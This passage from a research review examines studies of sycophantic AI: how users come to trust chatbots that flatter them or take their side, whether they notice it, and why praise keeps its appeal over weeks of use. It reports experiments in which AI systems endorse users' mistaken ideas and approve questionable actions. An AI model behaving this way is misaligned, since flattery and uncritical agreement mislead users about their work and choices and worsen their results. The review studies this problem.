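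Other studies found slower learning. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, describes ten trials per task. In each trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, saw whether it was correct and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule.

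People's reliance on the AI in this experiment closely followed their beliefs about it, unlike in Jones and colleagues' study, which gave no feedback. Both findings could be true if people act on their doubts only after seeing them confirmed, but the tasks also differed, since Biswas and colleagues' AI didn't argue with anyone.

Biswas and colleagues also found that trust carried over between tasks. When people's trust was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. An applicant may therefore trust an assistant's judgment of a whole letter too much because it corrected the grammar well.

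People can also react weakly to an AI's errors when money is at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. If the AI kept the same success rate, that chance would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so between one error and five, bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves, so their bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Errors on simple diagrams didn't reduce bids detectably more than errors on complex ones.

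Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment in a study of 450 people. Without either, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 20.0 percent of the time. With immediate feedback, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, they rejected 42.3 percent, still less than half. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study can't separate the effects of feedback and payment.

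Outside the laboratory, people have to notice errors for themselves. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. After encountering them, 49 percent of participants reported no change in their trust, while 31 percent reported a significant loss. Those who trust AI most may be the least likely to find its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more trust in chatbots were less likely to reach the right answer after a chatbot had given them a wrong one. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people over three rounds of problem-solving, participants' confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 percent, but they did not get correspondingly better at solving problems independently.

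Even an applicant who gets feedback may learn little from it. Suppose good letters lead to an interview 10 percent of the time and bad ones 5 percent. One rejection lowers the estimated chance that a letter is good from 50 percent to about 49 percent, and ten rejections lower it to about 37 percent. Participants in the experiments learned the truth within minutes, but this applicant could be rejected by ten employers and still not know whether the assistant was wrong to praise the letter.

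## How users judge an AI that agrees with them

Jones and colleagues tested an AI that argued for assigned answers. Other experiments have measured how people judge a sycophantic AI after a single session. In some, people trusted it less than the alternative, while in others they trusted it more or noticed nothing unusual.

### When agreement lowered trust

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants wrote down an answer, consulted an AI and then gave a final answer. They had to use the AI for the first question but could skip it for the other two. Half had standard ChatGPT, and the others had a customized version instructed never to contradict the user and to offer "praise, support, and agreement at all times".

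Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions. Only 29 of the 50 people with the sycophantic version did so. Rated trust in language models rose in the first group and fell in the second, though by less than one point on a five-point scale. The figure of 29 may overstate how much weight people gave the sycophantic AI, because a person can follow an AI that repeats their answer just by keeping that answer.

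Carro excluded 70 other people from the results, some because they ignored instructions and some because the customized AI answered accurately when it was not supposed to. Excluding this many people can make the two groups differ in other ways, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 47 and 29.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested compliments and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. All four versions of the chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked for the person's view. Two versions then argued the person's side, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One version of each kind gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants rated whether the chatbot seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please, and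 the researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Chatbot took the user's side | Chatbot presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Sun and Wang therefore estimate that taking the user's side lowered trust when the chatbot also gave compliments and raised trust when its tone was neutral.

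This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the gap in either row of the table could be due to chance, and only the reversal between the rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033). Authenticity is also only one influence on trust. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and users were less annoyed and found less fault when it took their side. Both effects were associated with higher trust. Sun and Wang estimated these influences separately, so it is unclear which of the four chatbots people trusted most overall.

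### When agreement raised trust or went unnoticed

People who discussed their own quarrels with an AI trusted it more when it took their side. The final version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, covered three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated the AI's answers about 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its competence and integrity about 0.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 7, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. They were also more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

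In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Approval again raised people's trust and their ratings of the reply. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its approval swayed their view of the quarrel just as much.

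People also didn't seem to find the approving AI less objective. They often described it as "objective," "fair," or "honest," and Cheng and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that people described the disapproving AI this way about as often. People who saw their advisor as more objective were more swayed by its approval. However, they could only judge its objectivity after reading its reply, so being persuaded may have made it seem objective.

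*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were. They then talked to a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or one with no special instructions. Talking to the validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

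Naveed and Fain found that making an assistant more sycophantic than its default gained it no extra trust. In their study of policy discussions, people rated their trust in the default assistant at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and ratings for the two openly sycophantic versions did not differ detectably from that. The accuracy-first version scored 3.73. Small differences are still possible, because the estimated gaps in trust were uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way.

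Sycophancy can also badly hurt users' results without lowering their ratings of the AI. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one, which is not reliably different from none. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 percent said they had noticed no difference. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the difference in results.

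| Experiment | Subject | Alternative to the agreeing AI | Trust in the agreeing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Lower |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Chatbot that presents both sides | Lower with compliments and higher without, through authenticity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | AI that disapproves | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Default assistant | No detectable difference |
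| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | Chatbot that corrects mistakes | No detectable difference |

### Whether users can check the answers

Agreement lowered trust in Carro's experiment and raised it in Cheng and colleagues', perhaps because people can look up when Napoleon died but not who was right in a quarrel. Carro tested the idea by showing half of each group the correct answer after every question. Among people with the sycophantic AI, rated trust fell significantly only for those who saw the answers. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned about an AI's errors only with feedback.

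Of the 25 people who used the sycophantic AI and never saw the correct answers, 16 followed it throughout, compared with 13 of the 25 who did see them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but both figures are well below those for standard ChatGPT, which 47 of 50 people followed throughout. Some people therefore stopped relying on the sycophantic AI without any proof that it was wrong. Even among the 16 who kept following it, 15 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

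They may have been suspicious because they knew they were guessing. If someone has a one in three chance of guessing each answer correctly, an AI that is always right would agree with three guesses in a row only about 4 percent of the time. A person who starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the AI always agrees with them should raise that to 59 percent after three agreements. A person who starts with the same estimate but is 90 percent sure of each answer should raise it only to 7 percent.

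Someone describing their own quarrel probably doesn't think of their side of it as a guess, so approval gives them little reason for suspicion.

Being able to check a result is also not enough if users can't tell whether the AI was at fault. The students in Bo and colleagues' study could see accuracy scores for the programs they were repairing, so they had some evidence of whether their changes had worked. But a poor score could mean that the chatbot gave bad advice, that the student applied good advice badly, or that the program was hard to fix. The students also had to decide which of several scores mattered. In Carro's quiz, by contrast, when the AI endorsed a wrong answer, the mistake was plainly the AI's as well as the participant's. A job applicant's situation is more like the students', because a rejection doesn't show that the letter was at fault.

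### How obvious the flattery is

Carro's sycophantic AI was enthusiastic about everything, and Carro acknowledges that people may have reacted to its tone as much as to its agreement. Many recognized the experience as abnormal and blamed the customized version or its instructions. They might have kept trusting an AI that flattered them more subtly.

Comments from Sun and Wang's participants support this. Among those whose chatbot complimented them and took their side, 26 expressed skepticism. One compared the chatbot to a human "yes man" and said "you tend not to take them seriously". A man whose chatbot took his side in a neutral tone thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. Without the compliments, he had no obvious sign that the agreement was automatic.

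Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their experiments with imagined quarrels. They wrote each reply in two styles, one plain and the other warm and informal. They estimated that approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was plain, but hardly at all when it was warm. Their measure of integrity includes being truthful and genuine, so it overlaps with what Sun and Wang call authenticity. However, the effect of style was only borderline significant, and style made no detectable difference to trust in the AI's competence or to how far it swayed people's view of the quarrel. Obvious warmth may make people doubt an AI's sincerity while they still accept its verdict.

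Other results fit less well. Sun and Wang's participants barely noticed the difference in tone. On a seven-point scale, they rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. So slight a difference seems unlikely to have put many people off. Naveed and Fain told their most sycophantic assistant to be warm and never to say that the user was wrong, but users didn't trust it detectably less than the default.

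The default assistant may already have been flattering enough to hide the contrast with the openly sycophantic versions. Naveed and Fain compared its feedback on work with and without the statement "I really like" the work. When one response was more positive than the other, it was the one given with the statement 94.7 percent of the time. The figure was slightly lower for both sycophantic versions.

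In Bo and colleagues' study, the sycophantic and corrective chatbots both sounded encouraging, so a student had to understand the technical advice to tell them apart. The sycophantic chatbot might call a student's mistaken idea "well-founded", while the corrective one might begin with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". When students brought a misconception to the sycophantic chatbot, they ended up relying on unhelpful advice in 47.4 percent of exchanges, compared with 3 percent for the corrective chatbot.

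If obvious flattery makes people suspicious, a sycophantic chatbot could be more persuasive if it agreed with them without complimenting them. Sun and Wang's results weakly support this. Of the people who had already taken a position on self-driving cars, 72.9 percent kept or strengthened it after talking to a neutral-toned chatbot that took their side, compared with 57.1 percent after talking to one that presented both sides. With about 56 people per group, this difference could be due to chance.

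### Whether the user's self-image is at stake

People may also be less skeptical of praise when they want it to be true. Most people would like to hear that they behaved well in a quarrel, but few care what the date of Napoleon's death turns out to be. The pattern across experiments roughly fits this idea. But the experiments also differ in whether people could check the answers, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

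Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer a better test of whether people trust approval because it protects their self-image. If they do, approval should raise trust more when the quarrel is their own than when they imagine being in a stranger's. The difference was small. Approval raised trust by 8 to 9 percent in live conversations about people's own quarrels and by 6 percent in the imagined quarrels with varied writing styles. In both, it raised ratings of quality by 9 percent and willingness to return by 13 percent. Protecting one's self-image therefore seems to explain little of the extra trust. The comparison isn't exact, because people discussing their own quarrel had a long conversation and the others read one reply. Imagining yourself in a quarrel may also be enough to make approval pleasant.

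Self-image may matter more for how much people enjoy a conversation. PsyPost reports that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, validation explained why people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot also made people more likely to think they were better than average. An applicant could enjoy hearing that their letter is excellent for the same reason, whether or not they believe it.

People can prefer agreement even on impersonal subjects. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics, and they still trusted the accuracy-first assistant less than the default. Perhaps they had a personal stake in being right, but the accuracy-first assistant's manner could equally explain the result. It was instructed to point out flawed assumptions without being asked and to "skip unnecessary praise and filler". Naveed and Fain note that they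 can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. Their writing study would have matched the cover letters more closely, but the trust ratings come only from the discussions.

### Which alternative people have in mind

The experiments disagree partly because they compared sycophancy with different things. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the disapproving AI was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might well trust such an advisor less whether or not they liked the flattering one. The researchers had no neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their result therefore shows that people trust an approving AI more than a condemning one, but not that flattery increases trust in an ordinary assistant. Naveed and Fain found no sign that it does.

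Carro's experiment compared an AI that just repeated people's guesses with ordinary ChatGPT, which could tell them something they didn't know. The AI that repeated their guesses was useless by comparison. The two results are compatible, since people can prefer approval to condemnation and still prefer new information to hearing their own guesses repeated.

Users also compare an assistant with others they have used. Most participants in Carro's experiment had used language models before and knew what a normal answer looked like. In the sycophantic group, 38 percent said they would keep using language models under different conditions, for instance by returning to standard ChatGPT. A new user would have no earlier experience to compare with, and someone who had only used a flattering assistant might take flattery as normal.

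Bo and colleagues' study shows that users can try two assistants without noticing the difference between them. The students used each chatbot on a different program, so they never saw two replies to the same question. They also had no reason to look for a difference, because nobody had told them there was one. The children in the tracing experiment had a much easier comparison, since both teachers judged the same six tracings. An applicant could make a similar comparison by giving the same letter to two assistants. If one finds a serious problem that the other missed, the applicant can check that problem without being an expert on cover letters.

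### When agreement should seem surprising

The best explanation for the results is that people become suspicious when agreement surprises them, though no single difference between the experiments explains every result. Carro's participants knew that some of their answers were guesses, so constant agreement was odd. Sun and Wang's participants may have found it odd that a chatbot began with a balanced overview, then suddenly praised their opinion and dropped the other side. People who already believe they are right have no reason to be surprised by agreement. This would include many of those who described a quarrel or discussed politics, and probably the students who were confident in a mistaken repair.

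This account is untested. A researcher could ask people how sure they are before the AI agrees with them, then see whether trust falls most among the least sure. Naveed and Fain recorded people's confidence before each discussion, so their data might allow a first test. A better test would randomly assign people to easy or hard questions, because people who are unsure of themselves may also differ in how much they trust AI.

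The account may also fail for praise of a person's own work. The children in Mizokawa's study had good reason to be surprised by "great!" after an unfinished puzzle, yet many believed it. An applicant who doubts their letter may be suspicious of praise for it but also want to believe it. None of these experiments tested praise for work that people doubted but hoped was good.

### How users say they detect flattery

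Outside the laboratory, some users do notice when an AI is sycophantic. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They read a selection closely to learn how people recognize sycophancy and respond to it.

The simplest clue was the wording, and users grew tired of answers that opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal. Others tested ChatGPT against what they already knew. One person who relied on it for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Some asked another model the same question, or compared the answer with a book or a web search. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question or objected to its answer.

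These methods largely avoid the difficulties that participants faced in the experiments. A user who submits a deliberately bad idea already knows the right verdict, and one who gives two models the same prompt can compare the replies directly. But the evidence for each method is anecdotal, and users can misjudge what they see. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that flattery began after May, although OpenAI released and withdrew its notoriously flattering update in April 2025.

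One user who had noticed the flattery learned to skip past the compliments to the substance of the answer, which is close to discounting in the strict sense. Many wrote instructions asking for criticism, and the researchers estimate that about 8 percent of the discussions concerned such instructions. Some switched to another model or stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one person that a project would succeed. After learning about the flattery, that person abandoned the project and no longer knew what to believe. This may have been an overreaction, because uninformative praise doesn't show that a project is bad.

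Others noticed the flattery and valued it. Some described it as support during a mental health crisis or after a traumatic relationship. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the discussions expressed positive feelings toward sycophancy or related behavior, and about 9 percent expressed serious concerns. Only 1.3 percent concerned a loss of trust. These figures are rough because they come from counting words associated with each theme.

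The figures also can't show how common it is to notice flattery. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 terms, including "sycophantic", "flattery" and "praise". People who write about a chatbot's flattery have usually noticed it, while users who believe every compliment have no reason to complain. Reddit's users also tend to be younger and more familiar with technology than the general public, and this forum attracts people especially interested in ChatGPT. Bo and colleagues' students give a better idea of how often people notice sycophancy when nobody has prompted them to look for it. Most of them used AI chatbots every day, and 17 of the 24 still missed it.

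## Why praise keeps its appeal over repeated use

Some of the ChatGPT users whose posts Noshin and colleagues studied had noticed the flattery and valued it anyway. They weren't necessarily making a mistake, because people can enjoy praise without believing it. An applicant told that their letter is "excellent" may like hearing it without raising their estimate of the letter. Only that estimate should depend on how informative the praise is, so in principle an applicant could discount an assistant's praise completely and still go back for more. Psychologists began testing how people respond to a computer's empty praise in the 1990s.

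### Flattery from early computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono (2011), in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, describe the game. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. If the guess was wrong, the player typed in a new question to help the computer do better. The computer then complimented two groups of players on their questions. The researchers told one group that the compliments reflected the quality of the questions, and told the other that they didn't. A third group got generic feedback.

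Players who knew the compliments were empty still felt better than the third group, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. They responded much like players who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that players thought the flattering computer was as smart as the one that was supposedly judging their questions.

The players' higher ratings of their own performance suggest that they partly believed the praise. Their better mood alone wouldn't show this, because someone can feel better and still discount praise. Nass and Yen think this partial belief is why people liked the flattering computer. However, each group had only about 14 people, too few to show that sincere and empty praise work equally well.

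Later experiments had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, summarize a 2004 study in which flattery affected only people with a lot of computer experience, who tended to believe the computer was telling the truth. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected the opposite, because they thought experience teaches people to see a computer as a tool. In Chiasson (2004), *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, children responded positively to a computer game whether or not it praised them. In *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), a recorded human voice did not make the computer's flattery more effective.

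Miura and Nittono repeated the guessing game with 60 Japanese students and told all of them that the feedback was random. One group got mostly compliments, another got mostly criticism, and a third got no comments. The compliments made people calmer, with an average score of 8.6 on a scale from 3 to 12, compared with 7.3 in the group that got no comments. But the compliments did not detectably raise people's self-esteem, their liking for the computer or their ratings of their own performance. Criticism made people like the computer less.

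These results suggest that people can find a compliment soothing without believing it. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers dropped ten people with extreme answers, leaving about 17 per group. Telling people that feedback is random also doesn't guarantee they believe it. When the researchers asked how far the feedback had reflected their performance, the average answer was 4.9 out of 10. People who had seen no comments gave similar answers, so some may have misunderstood the question.

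Flattery did not make people more compliant in these early experiments. Miura and Nittono also ran a quiz with 72 students, in which the computer sometimes suggested that an answer was wrong. Students who got compliments changed their answers no more often than the others, and some found the compliments irritating or hard to believe. In an earlier quiz experiment by Lee (2008), which Miura and Nittono describe, flattery made people trust the computer more but didn't make them accept more of its suggestions. Jones and colleagues did find that flattery correlated with persuasion in conversations with modern AI, but they didn't show that it caused the persuasion.

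The computers in these experiments displayed stock phrases. An AI assistant can praise a particular sentence in a cover letter and explain what is good about it. Such specific praise may be harder to dismiss, so the early experiments are a poor guide to how strongly people react to an assistant's praise today.

### When the pleasure outlasts the doubt

People may reject a compliment at first and still be influenced by it later. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) by giving participants a department store leaflet that praised their sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognized the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes.

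Chan and Sengupta distinguished people's *explicit attitude* to the store, their considered judgment, from their *implicit attitude*, an automatic reaction. To measure the automatic reaction, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question. These participants rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favorably than participants who could take their time (HKUST, 2010).

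In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54 percent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 percent of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that after three days people had less access to their considered judgment, so the automatic reaction guided their choice. In a third experiment, unfavorable facts about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their automatic one.

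The five-second limit is an indirect measure. People in a hurry may not have had time to think about the store's motive, so their answers may reflect one unfinished judgment rather than two separate attitudes. The coupon choice doesn't have this problem, but its percentages may be imprecise because at least one of the studies was small (55 students, according to HKUST). The choice also measured people's attraction to the store, and they could have preferred it without believing that they dressed well.

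The effect might show up in which advisor an AI's users choose. An applicant might dismiss an assistant's praise of their letter on Monday and continue to judge the letter accurately, but still return to the assistant on Thursday instead of asking a friend who hires people, because they remember the conversation as pleasant.

Chan and Sengupta also found that having people write about a trait they valued in themselves made them less responsive to the flattery, while having them write about something they wanted to change made them more responsive. Someone who has just received several rejections may therefore find an assistant's praise especially appealing.

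Readers see a leaflet's flattery once, but users see an assistant's in every conversation. The repetition gives them many chances to remember why they doubted it and to get bored with it.

### Three weeks with a flattering AI

The best test of repeated flattery is Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 people. All the AI versions ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed users' views. For the neutral version, a second step removed any affirming language from the replies. The challenging version was instructed to point out flaws in the user's reasoning.

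In Study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued understanding and recognition much more from the person than from the AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In Study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those with the sycophantic version felt it gave them more understanding, recognition and confidence about what to do next, but not detectably more practical advice.

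Study 4 followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that used no AI and only took surveys at the start and end. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user's plans or actions might be unwise, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

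Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood than users of the other two versions, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and intended more strongly to act on its advice. Feeling understood was the only session rating that rose over time, while the others, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. The feeling of being understood also rose in the neutral group, but less steeply. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it can't have come to understand people better by learning about them.

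People also remained inclined to ask the sycophantic AI for advice. Each week, they rated how likely they were to turn to their AI and to close friends or family. Both the sycophantic and neutral groups rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group, on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but it was small compared with the variation between people. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic AI would lean more toward AI advice only about 55 percent of the time.

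People who felt more understood by their AI were more inclined to seek its advice. In the researchers' analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the sycophantic AI's effect on that inclination, while greater certainty in people's opinions did not explain it. These findings are tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel understood. Still, the results suggest that people returned more to feel understood than to feel confident.

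### Whether the appeal fades

Another long experiment found that the appeal of a warm AI does fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking AI joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself as a friend might. Being relationship-seeking differs from being sycophantic, since a friendly AI can still disagree with its user.

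In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points as people grew tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the formal ones. They rated both kinds equally helpful, and these ratings remained stable.

People's attachment to the AI, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness increased over the month, and more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. After the month, people who had used these versions were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used the formal ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern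 that researchers associate with addiction. About 23 percent of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern.

Participants felt more understood over Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment but less understood over Kirk and colleagues' four-week one. One possible reason is that a sycophantic AI responds to what the user has just said, while an AI's jokes and stories about itself can become repetitive. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were also discussing government policy, and the two teams asked different questions about feeling understood. We can't tell which difference matters most.

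Neither pattern shows whether people learned to discount praise. Someone can tire of an assistant's compliments and still believe them, or enjoy every compliment without believing any.

### Choosing flattery after trying the alternatives

Users who have only one assistant may stay with it because they have nothing to compare it with. In Study 5, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people compare three versions of the AI in short conversations, one with each, about the same personal situation. The versions were labeled only "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C". Of the participants, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the versions made a detectable difference.

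People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say they chose it because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So at least some people seem to have noticed that the most pleasant AI was not the most objective, and people weighed these qualities differently.

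The study is limited evidence about praise for someone's work. People exchanged only three messages with each version, and they discussed personal situations, where they may have wanted sympathy. The researchers asked which AI they wanted to keep talking to, not whose opinion they trusted. Someone who prefers the sycophantic AI for a chat about a bad week could still prefer the challenging one for help with a cover letter.

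### Why comfort gives users no reason to discount

In Li and Steyvers' model, people learn how far to trust an AI by finding out whether its answers were right. An applicant who wants reassurance about a letter judges the assistant by whether they feel reassured. They find out within seconds, and a flattering assistant almost always succeeds. From the applicant's point of view, it has an excellent record, whether or not the letter is good.

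Comfort may also keep people from finding out that praise was undeserved. In Ibrahim and colleagues' Study 3, 592 people talked through a situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough, and they expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. An applicant who feels this way about a letter may never show it to the friend who would have found the problem.

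In Study 4, however, people didn't spend less time with others. Those with the sycophantic AI were a little less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers' analysis suggests that people were comparing the AI with their friends and family, who seemed less satisfying because the AI made people feel almost as understood.

Study 4 doesn't rule out that people can learn to discount an AI's praise. The researchers never asked participants how accurate the AI's approval was or whether it would also approve of a bad decision, and they never told participants which decisions had been unwise. Participants might have realized in the first week that the AI always took their side, and kept rating the conversations highly because they enjoyed them.

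Two results hint that people gave the approval little weight as evidence. Over the three weeks, those with the sycophantic AI were not detectably more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. They also didn't come to rate themselves more favorably compared with the average person, unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' single-session experiments. But they intended more strongly to act on the AI's advice, which suggests that they took it seriously. Certainty is also an imperfect measure of whether people believed the AI's approval, because a neutral AI can make people more certain by helping them think a decision through.

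### The case for enjoying praise

People who know that praise is uninformative may still have good reasons to seek it. An applicant with ten rejections may need encouragement to write the eleventh letter, and a compliment can provide it even if it isn't evidence that the tenth was good. People treat a parent's praise this way when they are glad to hear it but wouldn't mention it in a job interview. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated an approving AI's answers more highly after just one session, and those people may also have been rating how the conversation felt.

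Users seem to separate some of these judgments. In Study 2, people credited the sycophantic AI with more emotional support but not with more practical advice. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the friendly AI more engaging but no more helpful. Nass and Yen describe an experiment in which people thought a computer that criticized was more intelligent than one that praised. They conclude that people prefer those who praise others but think those who criticize are smarter. Someone who makes this distinction can enjoy the compliments and look for criticism elsewhere.

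The comfort may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more than the relationship-avoiding one after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health or loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their three versions had similar effects on emotional well-being. This is a good reason not to expect therapy from an assistant, but a brief improvement in mood can still be worth having, as it is with a funny film.

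Comfort can also replace something more useful. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Perry argues that disagreement with other people is unpleasant but teaches us how to get along with them. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, objects that a sycophantic AI deprives its user of the truth. This objection is strongest when the AI is the user's only source of feedback. An applicant who has already received detailed criticism from a friend loses little if an AI then says something nice.

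The hardest problem for defending praise as a comfort is that people may be unable to enjoy it without also believing it. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, players thought better of their own performance after compliments they knew were empty. Players in Miura and Nittono's experiment became calmer, with no detectable change in how they judged their performance. Both experiments were too small to settle the matter. If Chan and Sengupta are right, even someone who dismisses a compliment may be drawn back to the flatterer a few days later.

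### Telling enjoyment from belief

To find out whether users are enjoying praise or being misled by it, researchers would need to measure both how a compliment makes people feel and how much they believe it. They could ask people to write a series of cover letters and have an AI praise every one. After each letter, participants would rate how the praise made them feel and say how much they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a professional recruiter, who hadn't seen the AI's comments, judged the letter to be good. Having money at stake would give them a reason to report what they really think.

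Suppose a participant would pay 50 cents before hearing the praise and 70 cents afterward. Their odds have risen from 1 to 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so they are treating the praise as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Indiscriminate praise should leave the price at 50 cents, a ratio of 1. If the ratio fell toward 1 over several weeks while the praise remained pleasant, people would be learning to discount it without losing the comfort. If the ratio stayed at 2.3, they would still be misled, whether or not they enjoyed the praise. A comparison group that heard no praise would show how much prices change just from people having more time to think about their letters.

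The researchers should ask participants for their price again three days later, before the recruiter's verdict. Chan and Sengupta's results raise the possibility that people dismiss a compliment at first and later forget doing so. A participant who pays 50 cents right after the praise and 65 cents three days later has discounted the praise only temporarily.

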